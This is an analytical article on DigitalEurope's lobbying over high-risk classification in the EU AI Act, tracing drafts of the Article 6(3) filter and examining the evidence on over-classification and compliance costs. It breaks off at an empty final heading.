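# DigitalEurope's lobbying on high-risk classification and the Article 6 filter in the EU AI Act

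## The first high-risk rule and DigitalEurope's response, 2021–2022

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, imposes light duties or none on most AI systems, and reserves heavy duties for those classed as high-risk under Article 6. Many systems qualify because they are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association for the technology industry, has argued since 2021 that use in a sensitive area should not by itself make a system high-risk. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with an exemption along those lines, Article 6(3), known as the filter, and legislators agreed on further amendments in May 2026. The first draft had no such exemption, and DigitalEurope's first response to it did not ask for one.

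### High-risk status and the two routes into it

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published in April 2021, placed most of the duties for high-risk systems on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider would have to manage risks throughout the system's life and test it against metrics fixed in advance. The training data would have to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The provider would also have to write technical documentation before launch, build in automatic logs, state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and design the system so that a person could monitor, override and stop it. It would also need a quality management system, a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the requirements), an entry in an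 EU database and the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. The organisation using the system, called the user in the draft and the deployer in the final Act, also had duties.

Systems outside the high-risk category faced very few requirements by comparison, such as a duty in some cases to tell people that they were dealing with an AI. There was no middle tier, so classification largely determined how heavily a system was regulated.

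An AI system could become high-risk by two routes. The first was through product safety law. An annex (Annex II in the drafts, Annex I in the final Act) listed EU laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system was high-risk if it was one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law required an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in a product that the manufacturer could certify alone was not high-risk under this route. The high-risk duties would not apply directly to cars, aircraft and some other products, but the Commission would take those duties into account when it wrote later rules for those sectors.

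The second route was Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. Article 6(2) of the draft, a single sentence, provided that systems on the list "shall also be considered high-risk". Karathanasis (2023), in *Guidance on Classification and Conformity Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems*, called this route "automatic", in contrast to the product route, which had conditions.

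Classification was automatic only for the uses each entry described, not for everything in a listed area. The employment entry covered recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications", and decisions on promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff, so payroll software fell outside it. But a system that fell within a described use was high-risk however minor its role. A tool that ranks job applicants and a tool that removes duplicate applications both arguably "filter" applications, and both would carry the full set of duties.

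The European Commission's method assessed the risk of types of use rather than individual products. Article 7 would let the Commission add new uses within the eight areas if they were at least as risky as those already listed, judged by criteria such as the severity of possible harm, the vulnerability of the people affected and whether they could easily reverse the outcome. This approach gives providers certainty, because they can check the list to see whether their system is high-risk, and no authority has to argue with them about how dangerous it is. However, it also means that some harmless systems must meet all the high-risk requirements.

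### DigitalEurope in Brussels and in the capitals

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then amend the proposal separately. Once each has a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in trilogues to agree on a single text, which Parliament and Council must both adopt. A lobby therefore needs access in Brussels, and access to the 27 national governments also helps a good deal.

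DigitalEurope had 134 corporate members in July 2026, according to its *Who we are* page. It also has 41 national trade associations as members and represents over 45,000 businesses in all, according to its *About us* page. On its *What we do* page, DigitalEurope presents this network as a bridge between Brussels and the European capitals. In its response to the Commission's White Paper on AI, DigitalEurope (2020) pointed to its seat on the High-Level Expert Group, which advised the Commission on AI before there was any draft law.

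DigitalEurope's membership list of August 2021 has close to ninety companies, and many of the best known are American (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia) or Asian (Huawei, Lenovo, Samsung, Sony, Xiaomi). The European members included Airbus, Bosch, Ericsson, Nokia, Philips, SAP and Siemens. Some members, such as HSBC, Mastercard, Bayer and Roche, were not technology firms in the narrow sense. Several had an obvious stake in Article 6. Workday sells personnel software, banks score borrowers, and Siemens Healthineers and Philips make medical devices. National associations also belonged, including Bitkom in Germany, Numeum in France and techUK in Britain, which by then had left the EU.

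### The paper of August 2021

DigitalEurope (2021) published its initial findings on the proposed Act on 6 August 2021, about three and a half months after the Commission's draft. It supported the basic design, calling the focus on high-risk uses "the right approach". It objected more sharply to a definition of AI so wide that it took in ordinary statistics and search methods, data requirements that it thought almost impossible to meet, and compliance costs that it expected to be "extremely high".

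DigitalEurope also liked the idea of Annex III, writing that a detailed list showed focus and gave legal certainty. But it wanted the entries to be "more concrete and thoroughly defined", to keep out non-critical systems and any "ancillary or trivial use" of AI that posed no safety risk.

DigitalEurope's one example was the entry on critical infrastructure, which it warned in a footnote could, as written, unintentionally include "AI-supported office management solutions". A water company, for instance, might use an AI tool to book meeting rooms and sort the post. If the entry's heading, "Management and operation of critical infrastructure", were the rule, that tool would need logs, human oversight and a CE mark, because a water company manages critical infrastructure.

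The European Commission's rule was the single item under that heading, however, and it covered only AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Room-booking software is not a safety component of a water supply on any ordinary reading. DigitalEurope's footnote quoted the heading but omitted this limit, which mostly resolves its concern.

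Software that schedules repair crews for a gas network would have been a better example. It also runs in an office, but a bad schedule could leave a leak unattended, so whether it is a safety component is a fair question. In its comments on the product route, DigitalEurope asked for more detail on how to identify a safety component. Its request for sharper wording therefore had some merit, even though its illustration was poor.

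The phrase "no safety risk" is a bigger difficulty, because most of Annex III has little to do with physical safety. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is on the list because it can discriminate and deprive people of their livelihoods. If DigitalEurope's standard is read literally, much of the list would count as trivial. DigitalEurope probably did not mean this, since the same paper acknowledges that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. But the paper also describes risks to rights as "more subjective and use case specific" and says that a provider would often be unable to assess them. DigitalEurope meant this as a complaint about the burden on providers, but it also weakens the case for letting providers decide for themselves whether their systems are risky enough to regulate.

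DigitalEurope also asked that, before adding a use to Annex III, the Commission produce "robust assessments showing evidence", consult stakeholders early and allow a long transition period. The Commission's draft already had criteria for additions, so the request was mainly about procedure.

All of these proposals would have worked by editing the Annex III list. DigitalEurope did not propose in the paper that individual low-risk systems be exempted if they clearly fell within an Annex III entry. Its language about ancillary and trivial uses hints at such an exemption, but the remedy it proposed was to list "more concrete use-cases".

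### The Council's "purely accessory" exemption

The general exemption appeared in the Council. Its working party on telecommunications began discussing the draft under the Portuguese presidency in spring 2021. The Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies wrote the compromise texts, and ministers adopted a common position on 6 December 2022. The text before them, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), replaced the automatic rule with a new Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list would be high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory in respect of the relevant action or decision to be taken" and was "not therefore likely to lead to a significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Council of the EU's press release (2022) called this a "horizontal layer" on top of the existing classification.

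The word "therefore" means that the risk has to be low because the output is accessory. A system whose output weighs heavily in a decision would stay high-risk even if the provider showed that the risk was small for some other reason, such as careful testing or an easy appeal. The accompanying recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, was a little looser. It would have made a system high-risk only when its output was important enough "to generate a significant risk", which left more room to argue about the risk itself.

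In that recital, the Council of the EU said that output of "negligible or minor relevance" to a human decision could count as purely accessory, and gave translation for information and document management as examples. Profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, would typically not count. An immigration office could thus run foreign-language letters through a translation tool without the tool becoming high-risk, while a program that profiled the applicants would normally remain high-risk. Document management is similar to the office software that DigitalEurope had worried about, but the similarity is not evidence that DigitalEurope got the example included.

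Beyond these examples, the Council left it to the Commission to specify when output is purely accessory. The Commission would have to do this within a year of the Act's entry into force by adopting implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under the authority of the law. A committee of national representatives would vote on them. Until then, providers would have had only the phrase and a few examples for guidance.

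Estonia thought this unwise. In comments dated 4 October 2022 (Council of the EU, *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*), it accepted that Annex III had limits and said the education entry had never covered a tool that corrects the grammar in a university's acceptance letters. Its first concern was decision-support systems, which only advise a human. Estonia argued that these had produced some of the most problematic cases for fundamental rights and must not be exempted. It also welcomed the removal of a separate provision in an earlier version of Article 6(3) for output that took effect without human validation.

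Its second concern was that nobody could apply the test reliably. Whether output is accessory depends on how the user treats it, but the provider has to classify the system before anyone uses it. For example, a vendor might sell a program that scores job applicants, with a contract stating that recruiters must treat the score as background information. If recruiters reject everyone below a certain score, the output is decisive, but the vendor can still cite the contract to argue that it is accessory. Estonia predicted that providers would write such terms, and that they would still have to make a subjective judgement even with implementing acts.

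One answer to Estonia's objection is that the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which the provider itself specifies, so the provider has some basis for its assessment. That offers little reassurance if the worry is that providers will specify whatever purpose keeps their systems out of the high-risk category. DigitalEurope had also conceded part of Estonia's point a year earlier, when it wrote that providers often cannot assess risks to fundamental rights. Estonia preferred a closed list of exempt uses. Failing that, it asked for wording that made clear this was a limited exception, and the December text was indeed written as a rule with an "unless".

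The Council of the EU also edited the list itself, which is closer to what DigitalEurope had asked for in 2021. It deleted three law enforcement and border uses, added life and health insurance, and let the Commission remove entries as well as add them. It explained that safety components of critical infrastructure are systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and property, such as water pressure monitors. Room-booking software plainly falls outside that definition, and the repair-crew scheduler probably does too. But the Council also extended the same entry to critical digital infrastructure, giving fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. Several DigitalEurope members run such centres.

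### The joint statement of 5 December 2022

The day before the ministers met, DigitalEurope and its national associations made four recommendations to the member states in a *Joint Statement* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2022). They asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, including a round of testing before the law took effect. They wanted duties to fall on the right company in the supply chain, with companies free to divide them by contract. They also asked the legislators to remove conflicts with existing laws on machinery and medical devices, and they wanted national authorities to coordinate enforcement.

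None of the four points concerned classification. The one about machinery and medical devices touched on the product route, but it was about duplicate procedures, not which products should be high-risk. The signatories repeated their support for the focus on high-risk uses and credited the Council's work under the Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies with increasing legal certainty. They also briefly mentioned an estimate that compliance would cost a firm of 50 employees over €300,000.

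Other business groups also commented on classification at the time. On 30 November, BusinessEurope (2022), the general employers' federation, commended the Council's work on it but listed one of its remaining concerns under the heading "High-Risk Classification Needs More Nuance". Bitkom, a member of DigitalEurope, found the Council's risk classification too vague and wanted an assessment tied to each specific application. That goes further than anything in DigitalEurope's August 2021 paper.

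DigitalEurope may have been content with "purely accessory", its members may have disagreed about it, or it may have thought the other four points more urgent with a day to go. The statement does not show which, and it does not rule out private lobbying on Article 6 or other papers from these two years. In August 2021, DigitalEurope had promised to follow its initial findings with an in-depth analysis and concrete recommendations. DigitalEurope (2023) published a detailed comparison of the Council's text with Parliament's, which by then had its own test of significant risk, on 16 October 2023, during the trilogues.

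## DigitalEurope's two-part test and the adopted Article 6(3), 2023–2024

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, six months after the Council. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a summary of the adopted text, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Like the Council, Parliament gave up the automatic rule for Annex III, but its exemption was based on how much harm a system could do, whereas the Council's "purely accessory" test started from how much a system's output mattered to a decision.

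### Parliament's significant risk criterion and notification

The Council of the EU reprinted Parliament's text alongside the competing drafts in a note of 25 September 2023. Under that text, a system within an Annex III entry would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, a significant risk to the environment would also be enough.

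A recital told providers to judge significance by considering the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the harm together, and then whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. A severe but unlikely harm to one person might qualify, and so might a mild harm that was likely to affect a whole group for years. Parliament left the threshold to Commission guidelines, due six months before the law entered into force.

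A provider that thought its listed system was not high-risk would have to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, or to a new EU-level AI Office if the system was meant for several member states. A one-page summary could be enough. The authority would then have three months to object. The provider could launch the system during that time, but would face a fine if it had misclassified it. Even if the authority did not object, it could still intervene later if the system presented a risk.

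After the committee vote in May, DigitalEurope's *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023) said that, at first glance, the text "strikes a good balance". In June, its *'A text we can work with'* (2023) welcomed the flexibility that self-assessment would give companies, but warned that national authorities would need many more resources to handle "the expected volume of paperwork".

### The paper of 16 October 2023

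That warning had become a full objection by the autumn. DigitalEurope's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) called significant risk a "superior criterion" to the Council's wording, and proposed to merge the two approaches. An Annex III system would be high-risk only if it met both of these conditions:

- it presents a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights; and
- it makes decisions autonomously, or it directly informs them, materially influencing the decision and diminishing "an individual's decision-making autonomy".

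The individual is presumably the person making the decision, such as a recruiter or loan officer, since DigitalEurope presented the second condition as a matter of human oversight.

DigitalEurope's two-part test would have exempted more systems than either the Council's or Parliament's text, although DigitalEurope described it as a merger of the two. The Council's text would have exempted a system only if its output was accessory and the risk was therefore low. Parliament's would have exempted a system if the risk was low, whatever the system's role. DigitalEurope's test would have exempted a system if the risk was low or if a person kept enough control over the decision, so a system could have posed a significant risk to people's rights and still avoided all the high-risk duties.

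For trivial tools this makes little difference, because software that barely affects a decision rarely poses much risk. It matters for decision-support systems, which can do serious harm even when a person makes the final decision. The argument for exempting them is that a competent person will catch a bad recommendation, but human oversight is one of the high-risk duties. A provider exempted because a person was in charge would no longer have to design the system so that the person could understand and override it.

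DigitalEurope also wanted to remove notification for several reasons, the first of which was workload. Citing the Commission's working assumption that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, it warned that authorities might face hundreds of notifications a month. That assumption is a weak basis for the estimate, because notifications would come from providers who claimed that their systems were not high-risk. Still, the new authorities were likely to be short of AI specialists, and a three-month deadline on every file would have been demanding.

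DigitalEurope then argued that notification would amount to "pre-market approval". It said authorities might object simply to gain time, which could delay a product by up to 12 months, but it did not explain how the three-month objection period would become that long. It also said a provider would have to notify again after a substantial modification, such as a major software update. Parliament's text did not formally require approval, since providers could launch as soon as they had notified, but the threat of a fine would probably have made cautious companies wait out the three months.

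Its last objection, that authorities could be liable if they failed to review a notification properly, seems weaker. Under Parliament's text, an authority's silence did not certify that a system was safe, although national courts might still have held an authority liable for a negligent review.

DigitalEurope proposed that providers document their assessment and show it to authorities on request, instead of notifying them. It cited as a precedent the EU's standard contract clauses for sending personal data abroad, under which the parties record their assessment of the destination country's laws and keep it available for the regulator. This would be cheaper for everyone, but an authority would not learn that an exemption existed unless it already knew which company to ask.

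### The civil society objection

Many campaign groups opposed letting providers exempt themselves at all, with or without notification. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, a joint statement by 118 organisations including consumer and digital rights groups, called for a return to the Commission's automatic rule. The signatories argued that both the Council's and Parliament's texts would let a company subject to the law "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply". AlgorithmWatch (2023), another signatory, published the statement on 7 September.

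The signatories predicted legal uncertainty about which systems were high-risk and thought different national interpretations would split the single market. DigitalEurope shared the concern about inconsistency and wanted a central AI Board to coordinate the authorities. But it thought case-by-case assessment was worthwhile because it would make the Act "more granular".

Both sides expected authorities to lack the resources for enforcement. Amnesty International and the other signatories expected them to be unable to monitor self-assessments, and concluded that providers should not assess themselves. DigitalEurope expected them to be unable to read notifications, and concluded that providers should assess themselves without notifying anyone. The campaigners' inference looks stronger, since an authority too busy to read a one-page notification is unlikely to look for assessments that nobody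 has sent it. The best reply is that a few well-chosen inspections use scarce staff better than reading every notification.

The signatories also feared that unscrupulous developers would dodge the rules and undercut responsible ones. DigitalEurope's proposal offered little protection against this, except that an authority might ask for the documents.

### The September draft and Parliament's lawyers

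By the time DigitalEurope published its paper, negotiators were working on another model. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying and that signed the September statement, attributes the compromise to the Commission. The draft was in the Council of the EU's note of 25 September. It treated Annex III systems as high-risk by default and allowed exceptions if a system met at least one of three conditions:

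- it performed a narrow procedural task of low complexity;
- it confirmed or improved an accessory factor of a human assessment, without replacing the assessment; or
- it performed a preparatory task for an assessment.

Any system that profiled people would stay high-risk. The draft had no notification requirement. Providers would document their assessment before launch and produce it on request, as DigitalEurope would propose three weeks later. However, they would also have to enter the exempted system in the EU database, naming the condition they relied on and summarising their reasons. Authorities could carry out checks, and a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements would face fines.

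According to the same note, Parliament's negotiators wanted looser conditions for providers. The member states' ambassadors gave the Council presidency a revised mandate on 29 September, but the Council of the EU later reported that the trilogue of 2 and 3 October had been inconclusive on classification.

Parliament's Legal Service then criticised the compromise. In a passage quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, it wrote that the text "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk, and that this appeared to conflict with the Act's general aim of addressing the risks of such systems. Corporate Europe Observatory called the document a legal opinion. But in reply to an access request (Schmalenberger, 2023, *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*), Parliament said the Legal Service had issued no formal opinion,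 only an informal "non-paper" of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III.

The lawyers' criticism applies more strongly to DigitalEurope's proposal than to the draft they were reviewing, because the draft required a provider to show that its system performed one of three kinds of task, and DigitalEurope's test had no such list. Still, words like "narrow" and "preparatory" in the draft's list leave providers a lot to interpret.

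DOT Europe (2023), a trade association for internet companies, pressed in the opposite direction. It wrote to the negotiators on 23 October that the exemption was too rigid. It objected to treating all profiling as high-risk, and wanted profiling to count as high-risk only where it had significant legal effects on the person. It argued that flexibility should depend on the risk of the use, and that a blanket rule on profiling would indirectly create a broad new high-risk category.

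Neither side got what it wanted. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reported that leading MEPs kept the filter despite the lawyers' concerns, and kept profiling as high-risk. Their revised text added systems that detect patterns in decisions, and let authorities fine providers for misclassification. Parliament and the Council agreed on the classification mechanism at the 24 October trilogue, according to the Council of the EU. They reached a deal on the whole Act in December, and Parliament adopted the final text on 13 March 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2024).

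### Article 6(3) and 6(4) as adopted

The adopted text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, begins with the old rule that Annex III systems are high-risk. Article 6(3) then exempts a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exemption applies where the system is intended to do any one of the following:

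- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming files into categories;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect decision-making patterns or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment covered by Annex III, such as translating documents that an official will then read.

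For instance, a pattern detector might flag that an examiner has marked this year's essays more harshly than last year's. The September draft did not include this condition. The legislators also removed the requirement that a procedural task be "of low complexity" and the reference to an "accessory factor", so the final filter is wider in these respects.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so its provider cannot rely on any of this. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before launch, give it to national authorities on request, and register the system under Article 49(2). The European Commission can add or change conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that harmless systems are still being classified as high-risk, and must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that doing so is necessary to maintain protection. No change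 may lower the overall level of protection.

| Issue | DigitalEurope's proposal, October 2023 | Article 6 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An Annex III system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions | An Annex III system is high-risk unless it qualifies for the filter |
| Low risk | Enough for an exemption | Not enough unless the system also performs one of four kinds of task |
| Influence on decisions | Without autonomous decisions or material influence that diminishes human autonomy, exempt even if the risk is significant | Lack of material influence is one way of posing no significant risk |
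| Profiling | No special rule | Always high-risk |
| Notification | None | None |
| Documentation | Available on request | Completed before launch and available on request |
| Registration | Not proposed | Required |

DigitalEurope's test and Article 6(3) are most alike in procedure. In substance, they share vocabulary but use it differently. DigitalEurope made influence on decisions a separate condition that a system had to meet to be high-risk. In Article 6(3), a lack of influence only helps to explain why a system poses no significant risk, and the provider must still point to one of the listed tasks.

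### Three recruitment tools under both tests

Suppose a company sells recruiters three AI tools, all covered by the employment entry in Annex III. One converts CVs into a common layout, changing the headings and fonts but leaving out nothing the applicant wrote. It poses little risk and does not influence the hiring decision, so DigitalEurope's test would exempt it. Article 6(3) should too, because the tool performs a narrow procedural task and does not evaluate anyone. Unlike DigitalEurope's test, however, the adopted Act requires the provider to document its reasoning and register the tool. If the tool also condensed each CV into five "key strengths", it would shape what the recruiter saw, and the exemption would be much harder to defend under either test.

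Another tool corrects the grammar and style of an assessment that a recruiter has already written. DigitalEurope's test would again exempt it. Article 6(3) would too, because the tool improves the result of a completed human activity. This assumes that the tool doesn't change the assessment's meaning, since replacing "adequate" with "excellent" could change who gets the job.

The last tool ranks applicants by their predicted suitability, and a recruiter makes the final choice. Ranking applicants this way is profiling, so the tool is high-risk under Article 6(3) however carefully the recruiter uses it.

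Under DigitalEurope's test, it is uncertain whether the ranking tool is high-risk. The risk is probably significant, since a biased ranking could shut a group of people out of work. The ranking directly informs the decision and is likely to influence it. But the provider could argue that it does not diminish the recruiter's autonomy, because the recruiter can read every application and ignore the order. That argument is weak if there are 500 applications and the recruiter opens only the first 20. But the provider has to classify the tool before recruiters use it, so Estonia's objection to the Council's text applies here too. The profiling rule largely avoids this objection because it depends on what the system does with personal data.

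### DigitalEurope's influence on the final text

The October paper cannot have originated the filter, because the Council presidency had obtained its revised mandate 17 days earlier, based on a draft that already contained documentation on request and no notification. DigitalEurope compared the positions that Parliament and the Council had brought into the trilogues, so it was arguing against a notification procedure that the compromise draft had left out. The draft was restricted, and DigitalEurope may not have seen it. Some lobbyists did follow the confidential talks closely, though. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft, a DigitalEurope member, had adapted its position on foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, days before the relevant change in the talks became public.

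The dates are more consistent with DigitalEurope having supplied the phrase "materially influencing". It appears in DigitalEurope's paper and in the adopted Article 6(3), but not in the September filter, and the negotiators agreed on the mechanism eight days after the paper came out. However, they could also have taken the phrase from Parliament, which had used almost the same words in June. Parliament's version of Annex III, as reprinted by the Council of the EU, covered systems that "materially influence" decisions on admission to education and on hiring, promotion and dismissal.

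Other groups made similar requests. In February 2023, Insurance Europe's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), signed by fourteen trade groups but not DigitalEurope, asked for Annex III to include only uses that were "truly high-risk". The Polish business group Confederation Lewiatan endorsed Parliament's significant risk text for Article 6 in its recommendations, *EU AI Act* (2023). According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft also wanted to replace notification with internal assessments that authorities could request, and it too cited the authorities' lack of resources. Uber complained that the Act treated all AI used in employment as high-risk instead of assessing it case by case.

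Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) says that big technology companies were already pressing the Commission for self-assessment of high-risk systems when it was first drafting the Act. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, 84 of them with industry. In December, Corporate Europe Observatory called the agreed self-assessment a victory for Big Tech. The meeting figures make it plausible that industry as a whole influenced the filter, but they do not show what was said about Article 6 or isolate DigitalEurope's role.

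DigitalEurope could have influenced the text earlier. It had welcomed self-assessment and warned about paperwork in June, before the September draft existed, and it may have made the same points privately. Several groups were asking for similar things, and DigitalEurope probably added some support for a position that both Parliament and the Council had already moved towards.

DigitalEurope's response to the December deal, *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), does not mention the filter. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, complained instead that a last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models had turned the risk-based approach "on its head", and that companies would spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on AI engineers.

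## The evidence on over-classification and compliance cost

DigitalEurope claimed that the high-risk category would contain too many systems and that being in it would cost companies too much. These claims need separate evidence, because the number of systems in the category does not determine the cost to each provider. A large category also does not prove over-classification. If a third of all AI systems could do serious harm, a category containing a third of all systems would be about the right size.

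### The 10% assumption

The 10% figure behind DigitalEurope's prediction of hundreds of notifications a month comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced it for the European Commission. To estimate the cost of a law limited to high-risk AI, Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and that these cost the same to develop as any other. They warned that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on how the law defined high-risk.

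DigitalEurope called the 10% a "working hypothesis", but it derived a monthly workload from that figure without saying how many AI systems companies launch in the EU each year. Suppose they launch 50,000, Annex III covers 10% of them, and providers claim an exemption for a quarter of those. Authorities across the EU would then receive about 100 notifications a month. With 10,000 launches, they would receive about 20. Hundreds of notifications a month were possible, but the 10% figure does little to support that claim.

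In a footnote, DigitalEurope added that the share could be much higher in some sectors, and that the vast majority of medical technology products would be high-risk. That may be true, but medical devices mostly become high-risk through product safety law, where neither Parliament's notification procedure nor the filter applies.

### Surveys of systems and start-ups

A better test is to classify real systems. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 systems used in businesses. Under the drafts of the time, appliedAI classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not tell for the other 40%. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%. Even 18% is nearly twice the share the Commission study assumed. appliedAI found unclear cases in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, among other areas.

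According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), the 106 systems came from a library of use cases compiled in a project with Germany's economics ministry, and the institute classified them itself. They were not a random sample, and the institute acknowledges that the database, which later grew to 641 systems, consists mainly of industrial systems and is biased towards Germany and the EU. It also says that missing information about some systems contributed to the unclear results, so not all of the 40% reflects vague drafting. Because the work dates from 2023, it did not consider the filter in Article 6(3).

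The survey is good evidence that companies would struggle to classify their systems, and some evidence that the 10% figure was too low. It is much weaker evidence of over-classification, because appliedAI asked which category a system fell into, not whether it belonged there. A tool that ranks job applicants and one that reformats their CVs could both add to the high-risk count, but only the reformatting tool would support DigitalEurope's complaint.

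A later study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, looked at 628 start-ups, classed 142 as high-risk and could not classify 69. The high-risk share was 25% of those it could classify, or between 23% and 34% of the whole sample, depending on the unclear cases. The institute concluded that there were more high-risk start-ups than commonly assumed. This study, too, measures the size of the high-risk category, but it counts companies instead of systems.

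Classification has remained difficult since the Act became law. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, describe classification as complex and say it requires legal, technical and domain expertise. Two of the three work for Siemens, a DigitalEurope member with far more of that expertise than a typical start-up. The filter doesn't remove this difficulty and may add to it, because a provider has to decide whether its system falls within Annex III and then whether an exemption applies.

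### DigitalEurope's interviews with nine companies

DigitalEurope also gathered its own evidence. *Sandboxing the AI Act*, published on 1 June 2023, reports on nine start-ups and smaller companies, including Aleph Alpha, Graphcore and Veriff, from eight European countries. DigitalEurope chose them from past nominees for its Future Unicorn Award, and the research firm Savanta interviewed their representatives, mostly chief executives, in March and April 2023. Despite the paper's title, the companies did not build or test a system under the draft rules, as they would in a regulatory sandbox.

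About two-thirds of the companies interviewed had only basic knowledge of the draft. Several did not understand the thresholds between risk levels, and one had to reconsider its view that its products would not be high-risk. Companies that expected their products to be high-risk were nervous about compliance, while the others were not particularly worried. The interviews support the claim that the categories were unclear, at least to these companies, but DigitalEurope did not identify a harmless product that the draft would have made high-risk.

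The companies expected to pay for staff, conformity assessments and certification, but they could not estimate the total cost while the text was still changing. They thought the biggest burden for small firms would be the time taken away from product development. About half expected compliance to take 6 to 12 months, and others expected longer. DigitalEurope described the study's numbers as "indicative only", which is right because it had picked the sample, which was only nine companies.

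DigitalEurope gave more concrete cases in a 2025 brief, *Removing Regulatory Burden for a More Competitive and Resilient Europe*. In one, an IT consultancy abandoned a tool for screening job applicants because the Act required bias testing and, according to DigitalEurope, data protection law made the necessary data impractical to obtain. If so, that is a serious problem with the duties rather than over-classification, because screening applicants is a central example of what Annex III is meant to cover. Another case involved a healthcare company's tool for transcribing medical consultations, which DigitalEurope said was a type of tool the Act did not treat as high-risk.

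### The parts of the €300,000 estimate

In the joint statement of December 2022, DigitalEurope cited Renda and colleagues for its claim that one product could cost a firm of 50 employees "well over €300,000". The page it cited gives a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm that has no quality management system (procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and corrects its products). Only the top of that range is above €300,000.

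The numbers came from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, another DigitalEurope member. His estimates were for a company of 100 people launching one medical device. At a workshop, six of the 11 experts who responded considered them the most realistic. Renda and colleagues then scaled them down for smaller companies. For most items, they treated half the cost as fixed and half as proportional to staff, so a company of 50 pays three-quarters as much as a company of 100. They treated the yearly audit and oversight as entirely fixed, and staff training as entirely proportional.

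Applying that method to each item gives the following first-year costs for a 50-person firm with one product:

| Item | No quality management system | Existing quality management system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system, and training staff | €60,900–120,900 | €4,600 |
| First outside audit of the system | €24,400–48,800 | €24,400–48,800 |
| Setting up and auditing an information security system | €46,900 | €46,900 |
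| Documenting the quality management system | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| Documenting the product, and outside review | €9,800–28,100 | €9,800–28,100 |
| Yearly audit and oversight | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| **Total, rounded** | **€216,000–319,000** | **€159,000–202,000** |

An existing system therefore saves between €56,000 and €116,000, or roughly a quarter to a third of the total. The saving is probably larger, because the total includes the €62,400 salary of a person who oversees compliance, which makes up most of the last row. Renda and colleagues wrote that companies with an existing system would pay for this work anyway. Without the salary, the range falls to about €97,000–140,000.

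The estimate also assumes company audits and document review by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. This makes sense for a medical device, but under Article 43 of the Act, providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own conformity. Removing the outside audits and review lowers the estimate by another €60,000–88,000, to about €37,000–52,000 for a firm with an existing quality management system and about €156,000–231,000 for a firm without one.

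Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It covers the management systems and the conformity assessment, but not most of the work of meeting the Act's requirements, such as improving the training data. Renda and colleagues estimated that work separately at 17% of development costs, or about €29,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop. The figure falls to about €19,000 after subtracting the cost of what companies already do. They left out the cost of launching late and the cost of legal advice, which they found ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour. They also used a wage of €32 an hour, which most of the workshop's experts thought too low for AI specialists.

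The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, gives a similar estimate of €301,200 for a small or medium-sized company, falling to €229,444 if the company can use publicly supported innovation hubs and test facilities.

### The dispute over the 2021 study

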